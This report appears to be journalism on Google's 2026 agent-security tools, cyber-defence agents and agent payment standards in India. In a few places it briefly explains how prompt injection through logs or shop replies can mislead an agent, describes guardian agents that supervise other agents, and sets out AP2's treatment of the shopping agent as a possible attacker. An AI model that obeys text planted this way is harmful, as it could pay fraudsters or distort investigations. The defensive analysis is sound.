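CAPSEM was older than Google suggested when it announced that it was "open-sourcing" the project. The public code repository dates from 26 September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software.

The first version was a different kind of program. Google's *CAPSEM*, the repository's page that autumn, expanded the name as "Contextual Agent Privacy and Security Manager" and described a framework for setting privacy and security policies for agents, with no mention of virtual machines. By March 2026 the project had changed direction, and Capsem's notes for version 0.8 describe software installed inside a virtual machine and a proxy that records web traffic. Capsem's *v1.1* (2026) followed on 15 May, two months before the Bengaluru event. The July announcement therefore mostly publicized a tool that Indian startups could already download.

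CAPSEM had attracted little attention by then. In May its GitHub repository had 39 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and other developers had made six copies to modify. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a widely adopted security tool would normally have thousands.

In May, the repository also carried a disclaimer that CAPSEM "is not an official Google project" and that Google does not support it. Such disclaimers are common on code that Google's staff publish, and the licence lets anybody repair the program. Still, Google was recommending CAPSEM to startups as a way to "build securely from day one", and a startup that relied on it would have no assurance that Google would fix a flaw quickly.

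CAPSEM runs on recent Apple computers and on Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. A Windows version is planned. Until then, many Indian programmers will need a different computer to use CAPSEM.

### Agents in the data centre

A startup whose agents serve thousands of customers needs shared servers, because its programmers' laptops cannot run them all. One customer's agent may run beside another's on these servers, so the agents must be isolated from each other. Most of Google's later work has been on this problem.

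Google already had a tool called Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes, its open-source system for managing containers across many computers. According to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes*, the tool gives each task its own sandbox and can run thousands at once. Agent Sandbox is based on gVisor, a Google program that puts a second kernel, written as ordinary software, between an application and the computer's real kernel. The second kernel handles most of the application's requests, so fewer reach the real kernel, which all applications share. gVisor usually needs less memory than a full virtual machine but can slow down programs that open many files.

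In October 2026 Google described Agent Compute Engine, a much larger system. Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) argued in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that the usual building blocks of cloud computing were not designed to run hundreds of millions of agents. They compared the move to agents with earlier changes that had led Google to develop containers and its own AI chips.

Agent Substrate, which reached version 1.0 that autumn, deals with the cost of idle agents. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) estimates that an agent can spend 90 to 95 per cent of a session waiting for a model to answer or a person to review its work. Keeping a container running for each agent therefore wastes most of the money spent on it. Shutting the container down avoids that waste, but restarting it can take more than 20 seconds because the software has to fetch the agent's files and rebuild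 its memory.

Agent Substrate separates an agent's state from the machine that runs it. When an agent finishes a step, the system saves its memory and files and gives its place to another agent. When a new request arrives for the saved agent, the system holds the request, finds a free place among the running containers, restores the saved state and lets the agent continue. Google says this takes less than half a second. If 10,000 agents were each busy 5 to 10 per cent of the time, an average of 500 to 1,000 would need a place at any moment, although the startup would have to allow for busier periods.

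Security matters more on a server shared by several customers than on a laptop, because a successful attack could reach other customers. Google calls the shared kernel of ordinary containers "an unacceptable security risk" on such servers, and CAPSEM's developers raised much the same objection. Agent Substrate therefore runs agents with gVisor or in small virtual machines. Each agent also has its own network rules, which need as much care as CAPSEM's because an agent on a server can misuse a permitted website just as easily.

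On 5 November Google gave Agent Substrate, gVisor and a third project, OpenRL, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the independent body that oversees Kubernetes. According to *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026), the foundation had accepted them the month before into the Sandbox, its entry level for young projects. (The name has nothing to do with isolating agents.) Other companies can now help run the projects, so a startup that builds on them depends less on Google's plans.

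CAPSEM was not part of the donation. Google also sells Agent Substrate as a finished feature of its managed Kubernetes service. A startup in Bengaluru could reasonably use CAPSEM to protect programmers' laptops, provided somebody keeps the list of permitted sites short, but Agent Substrate is more suitable for agents that serve customers.

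## Sec-Gemini and research on cyber defence

Sec-Gemini is an experimental AI agent from Google that helps security staff investigate break-ins, whereas CAPSEM limits the damage a misled agent can do. In July Google opened version 3 of Sec-Gemini to "trusted" testers in government and business, including the online retailer Flipkart. The company also cited two related systems, Big Sleep and CodeMender, and announced research with the Indian Institutes of Technology (IIT) in Delhi and Madras.

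### From answering questions to reading logs

The first version dates from April 2025. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, described a Gemini model connected to security data that Google updates almost continuously. Without this connection, the model would have no information about flaws discovered after its training. The sources include Google Threat Intelligence, which tracks hacking groups; the investigation records of Mandiant, a Google company that responds to break-ins for clients; and OSV, Google's database of known flaws in open-source software. An analyst could ask about the hacking group Salt Typhoon and get a profile of the group along with details of the flaws linked to it.

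Google reported that this version beat other models by at least 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions about threats, and by at least 10.5 per cent at identifying the underlying cause of a flaw from its description. Burzstein and Tishchenko attributed the lead to the data sources, so the comparison partly measures access to Google's data. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd told CyberScoop that the combination could save analysts much of the time they spend putting such sources together.

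Sec-Gemini then moved from answering questions to examining evidence. Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Sec-Gemini would carry out the initial investigation in Timesketch, Google's free program for arranging computer records in chronological order. Google says version 3 can also automate the analysis of malware (hostile programs). Google does not appear to have published a technical description or test results for version 2 or 3, so the best evidence about Sec-Gemini comes from the 2025 Timesketch agent.

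### One investigation, from alert to report

Suppose a retailer's monitoring system raises an alert at 2:40 a.m. because a warehouse manager's account, which normally opens a few dozen customer records a day, has just downloaded 60,000. An investigation with an agent like the one in Timesketch might run as follows.

1. Collecting. The security team copies the logs from the manager's laptop, the login service and the customer database. Software converts their different formats into a single timeline.
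2. Searching. The agent starts from the download and works backwards. It finds that the account logged in from an unfamiliar device at 2:12, and that an unknown program had started on the manager's laptop the previous evening.
3. Testing explanations. The manager might simply have been working late on a new computer. The agent looks up the unknown program in the threat data and finds that it matches software known to steal passwords, which makes a break-in much more likely.
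4. Reporting. The agent writes an account of the night and links each statement to the log records behind it. It also lists what it could not establish, such as whether anyone copied the customer file out of the company.
5. Deciding. An analyst opens the linked records, checks that they support the account, and locks the manager's login. The company's lawyers decide whom to notify.

People can do all of this, but slowly. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025) says that a difficult case can involve hundreds of millions of log records and take weeks. Speed also matters legally in India, where companies must report many kinds of incident to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency agency, within six hours of noticing them.

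Kantchelian and colleagues tested the agent on 100 real computer systems that attackers had broken into, and reported high recall and precision. Recall is the share of the attack's records that the agent finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. If 40 of the retailer's 20 million log records belong to the attack and the agent flags 50 records, 36 of them correctly, its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 72 per cent. The 14 false leads would take an analyst perhaps an hour to check. Missing the other four attack records could be worse if one of them shows the intruder using a second account, because that account would stay open after the analyst locked the first.

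Attackers had compromised every system in that test, whereas most alerts in a real company are harmless. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the agent reconstructs a known break-in than of whether it can recognise a harmless alert. Attackers also choose some of the text that appears in logs, so prompt injection is a danger here too. The analyst's check in the last step is the main protection against both problems.

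### Who can use it

Google has never sold Sec-Gemini as an ordinary product. It offered the first version free to selected organisations and professionals for research. It has since invited open-source projects to register their interest, according to Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. Flipkart was the only version 3 tester Google named in July.

Flipkart is a demanding place to try such a tool because it holds the addresses and order histories of a very large number of Indians. Its participation shows that Google was willing to give it access and that Flipkart's security team thought the agent was worth trying, but not that Flipkart relies on Sec-Gemini, pays for it or has caught an attacker with it. Google published no results from Flipkart with the announcement. Useful results would include the time per investigation with and without the agent, and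 the number of the agent's reports that analysts had to correct.

Other companies can buy similar help. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* describes agents that gather evidence about alerts, while fixed procedures and human analysts control any action with serious consequences.

### Big Sleep finds flaws

Big Sleep looks for software flaws before attackers use them. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of specialists in undiscovered flaws. By November 2024 it had found its first flaw in widely used software, in SQLite, a small database program that is part of most phones and browsers. In 2025 Google's threat analysts saw signs that attackers knew of another SQLite flaw and were preparing to use it. Big Sleep located the flaw in time for a fix, and Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt.

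*Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reported Big Sleep's first public batch of 20 flaws in open-source software. The agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and a person verifies it before Google tells the software's maintainers.

More recent figures cover several tools together. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). That is an average of 536 per release, compared with fewer than 47 before. Big Sleep had worked on parts of Chrome in 2025, and early in 2026 Google built a broader system that used Gemini to search the rest of the browser. One of the flaws it found was more than 13 years old. Google attributes the increase to better detection rather than worse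 code, which is plausible given that the system found a flaw that old.

### CodeMender writes fixes

Agents that find flaws create work for the people who maintain the software. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive dozens of reports and have to write every fix themselves. CodeMender, another Google DeepMind agent, drafts the fixes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google had contributed 72 CodeMender fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after six months of development. Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

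A bad fix can be worse than none, because it may break the program or only partly fix the flaw while people believe it is gone. CodeMender therefore runs several automatic checks on its draft fixes, which Particle News listed.

| Check | How it works |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | Software examines the code without running it |
| Dynamic analysis | Software runs the program and watches how it behaves |
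| Fuzzing | Software feeds the program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it still fails |
| Differential testing | The old and new versions receive the same inputs, and software compares the results |
| SMT solver | A logic program tries to prove whether a dangerous condition can still arise |
| Critique agent | A second language model reviews the change |

If a photo viewer crashes when a damaged file gives the wrong size for a picture, CodeMender might add a line that rejects impossible sizes. Fuzzing would show whether other damaged files still crash the viewer, and differential testing would show whether ordinary photographs still open. Neither check would necessarily reveal that the new line also rejects a rare but valid format, so a maintainer who knows the program may catch an error that both checks missed.

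In October 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before submitting it. In its July 2026 post, Google described CodeMender as contributing fixes "directly" to open-source projects and did not mention this review. Engineers still review changes to Chrome after one group of agents drafts the fixes, another criticises them and a third writes tests. Android Authority reported that this system checks new code every 24 hours and stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May.

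Google expanded CodeMender after the Bengaluru event. A week later, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a small model that Google had fine-tuned to find and repair flaws. The model found 55 confirmed problems in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. On 29 July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects, would combine its bug reports with CodeMender's fixes. Companies can also run CodeMender on their own code with ordinary Gemini models, so an Indian business can try it without special approval from Google.

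### Research at IIT Delhi and IIT Madras

According to Google's blog post, IIT Delhi will work on detecting online scams and "financial fraud infrastructure" early, and IIT Madras will study cryptographic protections in firmware. According to the press statement that Telangana Today quoted, both institutes will research "agentic safety", including early threat detection and "next-generation Guardian Agents".

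A guardian agent is an AI agent that supervises other agents. It checks another agent's planned action against the organisation's rules and the purpose of the task, and can block the action or ask a person. If a customer service agent were about to refund 40,000 rupees for a phone that a customer claimed never arrived, a guardian agent could read the courier's record, see a signed delivery and stop the payment. Isolation alone cannot do this. But if the guardian is also a language model, a well-written false claim may fool both agents, so fixed limits on refunds are still useful.

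The scam research could count as "early threat detection", but firmware cryptography has little to do with supervising agents. It is therefore unclear which institute, if either, is building guardian agents. Google's post gives no budget, dates or researchers' names. Five months is a short time for university research, so a prototype or a published test would be early progress.

The topics in the blog post follow more naturally from Google's earlier work in India. In June 2025 the company published a Safety Charter for the country, covering protection of users from fraud, cybersecurity, and responsible AI. Adkins and Lobana (2025), in *Google’s Safety Charter for India’s AI-led Transformation*, cited losses of about 10.9 billion rupees in 2024 to fraud involving UPI, India's instant payment system. On the day it published the charter, Google also opened its first safety engineering centre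 in the Asia-Pacific region, in Hyderabad.

Fraud infrastructure generally means the websites, phone numbers and bank accounts that scammers set up before they approach anyone. Finding these early could protect people who would never recognise a scam themselves. Google usually measures progress by counting what it blocks. *Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts* (Kotsovinos, 2025) reports that by November 2025 its Play Protect service had blocked more than 115 million attempts in India to install apps with permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Such totals rise when scammers try harder as well as when defences improve. The research at IIT Delhi would be more convincing if it measured how much less money people lost.

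IIT Madras was already working with Google on cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's methods. Firmware is a sensible next subject because a device typically checks its maker's digital signature before running new firmware, and would accept malicious firmware if someone learned to forge that signature. A payment terminal or electricity meter may also stay in use for 15 years. Google has not said whether the new project deals with quantum computers. The institute's Centre for Responsible AI is also helping to develop a Hindi version of a safety test for AI models, under a separate 2025 agreement.

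### Defenders and attackers

Tools that find flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. The group had also identified, for the first time, criminals who had a working attack on an unknown flaw and, it believed, had used AI to develop it. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reported that the criminals had planned to use the attack widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented this.

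Defenders have had the larger documented successes in 2026. Besides the Chrome fixes, Mozilla found more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to SecurityWeek. An AI system from the company AISLE found all 12 of the flaws announced in January in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's web traffic (Schneier on Security, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, 2026). This evidence is lopsided because companies publicise the flaws they fix, while successful attackers stay quiet.

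Google's newer models show how quickly the abilities on both sides are growing. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October and Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. The scores below are percentages from Google DeepMind. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains what the tests measure.

| Test | Ability | Argon | Carbon | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
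| SEC-bench Pro | Finding flaws in real software | 83.4 | 88.2 | 29% |
| ExploitGym | Determining whether a flaw can be exploited | 42.0 | 54.8 | 22% |
| CWE-bench | Fixing flaws | 68.0 | 71.0 | 9% |

The ability to fix flaws improved least, both in points gained and in the share of failures removed. That supports Popa and Flynn's warning that agents are getting better at finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The middle ability helps both attackers and defenders, since a defender with 500 reported flaws needs to know which ten are dangerous. Google ran these tests without the safeguards that make the public models refuse harmful requests, so an ordinary user should get less help with an attack than the scores suggest.

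Carbon also resisted every attack in a prompt injection test, where Argon had failed 0.7 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging for agents such as Sec-Gemini that read attackers' text, but real attackers can keep inventing new wording after a test ends.

Google's main answer to the danger is to give defenders new models first. Its Fairwind Program began in September with more than 650 partners worldwide. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) argued that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities. Google said Argon, which also went to vetted defenders first, had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

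The window for Carbon was short. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* on 10 November, 13 days after its introduction. Google can find a flaw in Chrome, fix it and distribute the repair in that time, because it owns the code and the browser updates itself. A hospital in Bihar that runs an old records system may wait months for its supplier to provide a repair. Publishing a repair can also increase the danger for a while, since attackers can use it to locate the flaw before everyone has installed it.

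AI therefore probably favours defenders who control their own software and can update it quickly, while organisations that cannot may become less safe. Sec-Gemini is more likely than Big Sleep to favour defenders, because an attacker gains much less from a tool that reads a victim's logs than from one that finds flaws. But small organisations are unlikely to get early access to either. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits the use of its cyber models to internal security teams, which a small clinic or shop does not have. Google's support for university cybersecurity clinics may help small organisations more. In 2025 it gave the Asia Foundation another $5 million to pilot more than ten new clinics in the region, including partnerships with Indian universities to help students and small businesses.

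## Standards for logins and payments by AI agents

In July 2026 Google promoted three published technical standards that any company's software can follow. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) makes stolen logins much less useful. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a person has allowed an agent to buy. Google had introduced all three by September 2025, so the main news in Bengaluru was that it wanted Indian developers to adopt them.

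### A key that stays in the device

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a session cookie, a long random code that the browser sends back with every request. The site treats whoever sends the code as the logged-in user, so the user doesn't have to type a password on each page. But malware can copy the cookie to an attacker's computer, where the attacker can use it to open the account. Fingerprints and one-time passwords do not prevent this, because the owner has already passed those checks. Helme says in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* that a stolen cookie can be "vastly more powerful than a stolen password".

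DBSC adds a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one that produces signatures and a public one that can only check them. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes the procedure.

1. Registration. After the login, the site asks the browser to start a bound session. The browser creates the two keys, normally in the device's security chip. The private key stays there, and the site receives the public one.
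2. A short-lived cookie. The site issues a cookie that soon expires, say after ten minutes.
3. Renewal. When the cookie expires, the site sends the browser a fresh challenge to sign with the private key. The site checks the signature and issues a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it for the rest of its ten minutes but cannot renew it from another computer, so Google's claim that stolen cookies become "instantly useless" is slightly overstated.

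DBSC does not protect a session from malware that is still running on the owner's computer, since the malware can probably request signatures from the chip too. Malware present before the login can register a key the attacker controls. DBSC still helps because an attacker usually has to work from the owner's machine, where security software has a better chance of detecting the attack.

It also does little to stop a misled AI agent. An agent working in its owner's browser uses the right device and key, so a site has no reason to reject its request to send money to a fraudster.

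DBSC is still a draft, although Google called it an "open W3C standard". The W3C published it in August 2025 as a First Public Working Draft, warning against citing it "as other than a work in progress". All three editors work for Google. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, calls DBSC a "proposed web standard". In August 2026 Chrome was the only browser to have released it, according to Report URI, a web security company that uses DBSC on its own site. Microsoft's *Device Bound Session Credentials* describes a trial in the Edge browser that was due to end in October 2025.

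Users may not notice when their session isn't bound to their device. On a computer without suitable hardware, Chrome logs them in with an ordinary cookie. Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* lists other cases in which the browser falls back to a long-lived cookie if the site has kept one. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes bugs that logged Report URI's users out at random, and two that silently turned protected sessions into ordinary ones. An Indian bank that adopts DBSC should therefore measure how many of its customers' sessions are bound to a device.

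### How agents find and message each other

Suppose a woman in Jaipur wants a pressure cooker, and her shopping agent contacts a kitchenware shop's agent. Under A2A, the shop's agent has an Agent Card, a short file that lists what the agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in. The shopping agent reads the card at a standard web address, then asks for 5-litre cookers.

The shop's agent opens a task with its own number and status. It can change the status to show that it needs something, such as a postcode, and later mark the task as complete and attach a list of products. The two agents can use the number to resume after an interruption. Neither needs access to the other's model or private data.

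Nguyen's *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* places AP2 in a layer above A2A. The agents can agree on a cooker through A2A, but the shop also needs proof that the woman has authorised the purchase. She needs protection too, because A2A cannot guarantee that a shop is honest. The shop writes its own Agent Card, and the shopping agent's model reads the shop's replies as text, so they can contain a prompt injection.

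### What the buyer and the shop sign

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to AP2's introduction. That assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase.

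AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the buyer's click with two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The shop signs its offer, including the goods and the price, and each mandate contains a hash of that offer, a kind of checksum that reveals any change. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, the signature on the buyer's side also covers the shop's signature.

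The buyer can authorize a purchase in two ways. If she is present, she sees the final offer and signs to approve it. If she wants the agent to buy while she is busy, she signs a set of limits beforehand, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It therefore forbids using a language model to run the screen on which the buyer gives her approval, and it requires ordinary fixed code for every check of a mandate. A planted instruction might cause the agent to choose a bad cooker, but it should not be able to raise the buyer's spending limit.

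Google's July post called AP2 "Agents-to-Payments" and described it as a protocol for purchases under $100. The specification contains no such limit.

### A pressure cooker for 2,800 rupees

The woman in Jaipur asks for a 5-litre cooker that works on an induction stove, costs no more than 3,000 rupees and arrives by Friday. She wants the agent to buy it while she is at work. If she paid by card, the purchase would go as follows.

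1. The agent turns her request into a set of limits. The trusted screen displays them and she signs. The signed limits name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire on Friday.
2. The agent finds a cooker for 2,800 rupees, about $30. The shop signs an offer with the model, price and delivery date.
3. The agent signs the two mandates for this offer.
4. The company that holds her card details compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
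5. The shop checks that the offer is the one it signed and that it fits her limits on the goods. Its payment processor then charges the card.
6. The agent receives a receipt from the shop for the order and one from the processor for the payment.

The agent may not use the same signed limits for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. Without this rule, it could buy a cooker from each of five shops and stay within the limits every time.

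Suppose the agent misreads the request, and an aluminium cooker arrives that does not work on her stove. The two mandates and two receipts form the record for a dispute. An investigator can recompute the hashes to confirm that all four belong to the same purchase, then see what the buyer and each company approved. AP2 leaves others to decide who pays, but the record would point to different people depending on where the mistake happened.

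| What went wrong | What the record shows | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left "induction" out of the limits, and she signed without noticing | A purchase within her limits | The woman, unless the shop takes the cooker back or the agent's supplier compensates her |
| Her limits said "induction", but the shop's software accepted an order for an unsuitable model | An order outside her limits | The shop, which should have rejected it |
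| The shop wrongly described the cooker as suitable for induction | An offer that does not match the goods | The shop, under ordinary consumer law |
| The agent chose a cooker that cost 4,000 rupees | A payment above her limit | The company that released the payment credential |

The omitted word is the hardest case because every signature is valid and every check succeeds. AP2 can prove that she signed the limits but not that the agent understood her. Approving the final offer herself would give her another chance to notice the omission, though she might not read a $30 offer closely. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, raises a milder version, in which an agent picks a cheaper product than the one the customer normally buys.

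She may also have trouble getting the evidence. AP2 lists only the shopping agent and the shop as possible sources of the checkout records, and she may be in dispute with both. The specification does not say how long they must keep the records or how she can get them.

Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, proposed a similar division of losses at a conference in Mumbai in October. He said a customer who gives an agent poor instructions might bear the loss, but the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay if it exceeds clear instructions. Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) also quoted Rishi Chhabra, Visa's head in India, who said the existing rules "were defined in a human world". Kamdar's rule seems fair when the customer wrote the instructions, but much less so when the agent drafted them and left out a word, because the customer would then pay for the software's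 mistake.

Indian law does not yet settle who is liable when an AI agent acts independently. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) reported on a discussion paper from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, about how existing legal doctrines apply in such cases. The council was still asking companies for comments.

New rules from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) take effect on 1 January 2027, but they mainly deal with fraud, extending the limits on customers' losses to more kinds of fraudulent transaction (RBI, 2026). According to ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), customers owe nothing if the bank's negligence caused the fraud or, in some cases, if the breach happened elsewhere and they reported it in time. The RBI defines an unauthorised transaction as one "not authorised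 by a customer". A customer whose AI agent misreads an order has authorised the agent, so the payment would probably not count as unauthorised.

She would have a better case if a fake shop had tricked the agent. Informist's *RBI issues draft norms on customer liability in digital transactions* reported that the March draft offered victims who lost up to 50,000 rupees the lower of 85 per cent of the loss and 25,000 rupees, once in a lifetime. Under that draft, she would get back 2,380 rupees of a 2,800-rupee loss. The final rules also provide compensation for small frauds, though the amounts may differ.

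### UPI and the Reserve Bank's rules

Most Indians would want an agent to pay through UPI, the instant payment system. Seth reports that UPI handled a record 24.51 billion payments worth 29.82 trillion rupees in August 2026. The average payment was about 1,200 rupees ($13), so UPI routinely handles the small purchases people might give to an agent. However, AP2 began with cards, and the AP2 overview lists UPI only as planned for later versions.

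The Jaipur purchase would also face a legal obstacle. The *Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* require two proofs of the customer's identity for most domestic digital payments. Unless the customer uses a card in person, at least one proof must be unique to that payment, such as a one-time password. The woman's advance signature would probably not be enough, since she does nothing when the agent pays. The RBI exempts small contactless payments, road tolls and later payments in a recurring series, among others, but not a one-off purchase by an agent. A bank that lets a payment through without following the rules must repay any resulting loss in full, so banks have good reason to refuse such purchases until the RBI allows them.

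UPI already has two features that come close to supporting payments by AI agents. UPI Circle lets an account holder give someone else limited authority to pay, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, wants to extend this to agents. Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Forkast gives Reserve Pay's current limit as about 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days.

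Indian trials have built on these features. In October 2025 the payments company Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI began a pilot in which ChatGPT users could order from the online grocer BigBasket. Business Today's *Razorpay, NPCI, OpenAI launch pilot for agentic payments* (2025) reported that the agent could pay only with the user's explicit approval. Patil's *NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments* (2026) described a similar test with Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 NPCI demonstrated pilot purchases through AI platforms such as Google's Gemini, according to FF News' *NPCI Showcases Live Demonstration of Agentic AI-based IoT Payments with UPI* (2026).

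NPCI's next step was a common system called the Unified Agentic Protocol (UAP). On 1 September Reuters reported that it would let agents make small payments without approval for each one (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, Apetrei (2026) said groceries were a likely first use, and that purchases during sales and investments at a chosen price could come later. The plans included spending limits, identity checks, a record of each agent's actions and rules on liability.

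NPCI had planned to launch UAP in Mumbai on 10 September but told the industry late the evening before that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI was waiting for the RBI's clearance and would spend the next few months on user protection and liability. NPCI does not appear to have launched UAP by early December.

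The RBI has shown more interest in adding approvals than in removing them. In November it proposed letting a trusted person approve online transfers, though it dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). In a speech published on 7 December, deputy governor Swaminathan J. asked how a bank could tell a payment the customer wanted from one an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials. He said institutions may delegate tasks to technology but "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences" (Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026)). AP2's separate key for the agent partly solves this problem, because it lets a bank see that an agent made the payment, but not whether the customer wanted the purchase.

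### Rival protocols

The protocols overlap but do not all do the same job. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* explains that AP2 deals only with authorisation and neither moves money nor places orders, so a shop could combine it with some of the others.

| Protocol | Main developer | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | Proving what the buyer allowed | Version 0.2 published; cards first, UPI planned |
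| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout at participating shops | Public since September 2025 |
| x402 | Coinbase | Payments between programs over the web | Usable alongside AP2 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Helping shops recognise genuine agents | In development for India |
| Agent Pay Acceptance Framework | Mastercard | Card payments by agents | First Indian demonstration in the first half of 2026 |
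| P3P | Pine Labs, an Indian payments company | UPI payments after one authorisation | Live since June 2026 |
| UAP | NPCI | Registering agents on UPI and limiting their powers | On hold |
| RuPay Agentic Protocol | NPCI | Agent payments with India's RuPay cards | In development |

None of the developers appears to have published figures that would allow readers to fairly compare how much each standard is used. AP2 has many supporters, but a company can support a standard without processing any payments with it. P3P is the furthest along in India because customers can already use it with UPI, but it is unclear how many do.

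The standards also differ in who controls them. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. Visa, Mastercard and Pine Labs each develop their own protocols. NPCI, which belongs to a group of banks, needs the RBI's permission for UAP. This requirement has slowed UAP, but it also means a public regulator will examine the liability rules before customers depend on them.

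### Open standards and the companies that write them

The practical case for a common standard is strong. If each of 20 shopping agents needed a separate connection to each of 1,000 shops, developers would have to build 20,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and shop would need to add support only once, 1,020 pieces of work in total. A small shop in Jaipur could then sell to customers of any agent without choosing between Google and OpenAI. Google also argues that trust "cannot depend on any single company's proprietary technology". Publishing the design lets outsiders look for flaws before criminals exploit them.

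The objection to these standards is that large companies write them and decide what they support first. AP2 supports cards before UPI, which suits the card networks among its first backers better than it suits most Indian shoppers. Google can also use Chrome's share of the browser market to put DBSC into wide use before other browser makers agree to it. One person familiar with NPCI's plans told Business Standard that India "needs its own protocol for payments".

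The W3C's process provides some protection for DBSC. The consortium normally expects at least two independent implementations before it approves a standard, so Google will probably need another browser maker to adopt the design. Payments have no equivalent safeguard, and a few companies can still dominate an open system. Any approved app can use UPI, but PhonePe and Google Pay together handled more than 80 per cent of its payments in 2025. The same could happen with shopping agents even if every company follows the same protocol. NPCI could at least require agents' suppliers to give customers their signed records on request, so that the woman in Jaipur could prove what she had ordered without the shop's help.

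## Support for startups and the figures for the app economy

Google runs programmes for Indian startups that range from one-day design sessions to introductions to large corporate customers. In July it announced training for 10,000 app developers and three accelerators, which give selected companies a few months of mentoring. It also published an estimate that its Play app store and Android had generated 5.3 trillion rupees (5.3 lakh crore, or about $60 billion) in India in 2025. Nearly all of this appears to be spending on things like phones, mobile data and online shopping. Indian app makers earned less than 0.2 per cent of it through the store.

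### Help for each stage of a company

Google offers separate support to companies building a first product, companies with a working product, and companies ready to sell to large customers.

| Stage | Programme | What a company gets | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | Sprints | One day of design work with Google's engineers | Not stated |
| First product | Immersion Program, with the investor Antler | Workshops on technology and finance, then a chance to pitch to investors | 30 in the final round |
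| First product | Hub at T-Hub, Hyderabad | A base, with advice on technology and on running a company | 100 |
| Working product | Google for Startups Accelerator: India | Three months of mentoring and access to Google's AI | 20 |
| Working product | Google Play Accelerator India | Help with the design and worldwide distribution of apps and games | Not stated |
| Working product | Google DeepMind Accelerator APAC | Three months of support for environmental projects, with specialised models for mapping, farming and weather | Not stated |
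| Large customers | Market Access Program | Sales training, time in foreign markets and introductions to companies' technology chiefs | Not stated |

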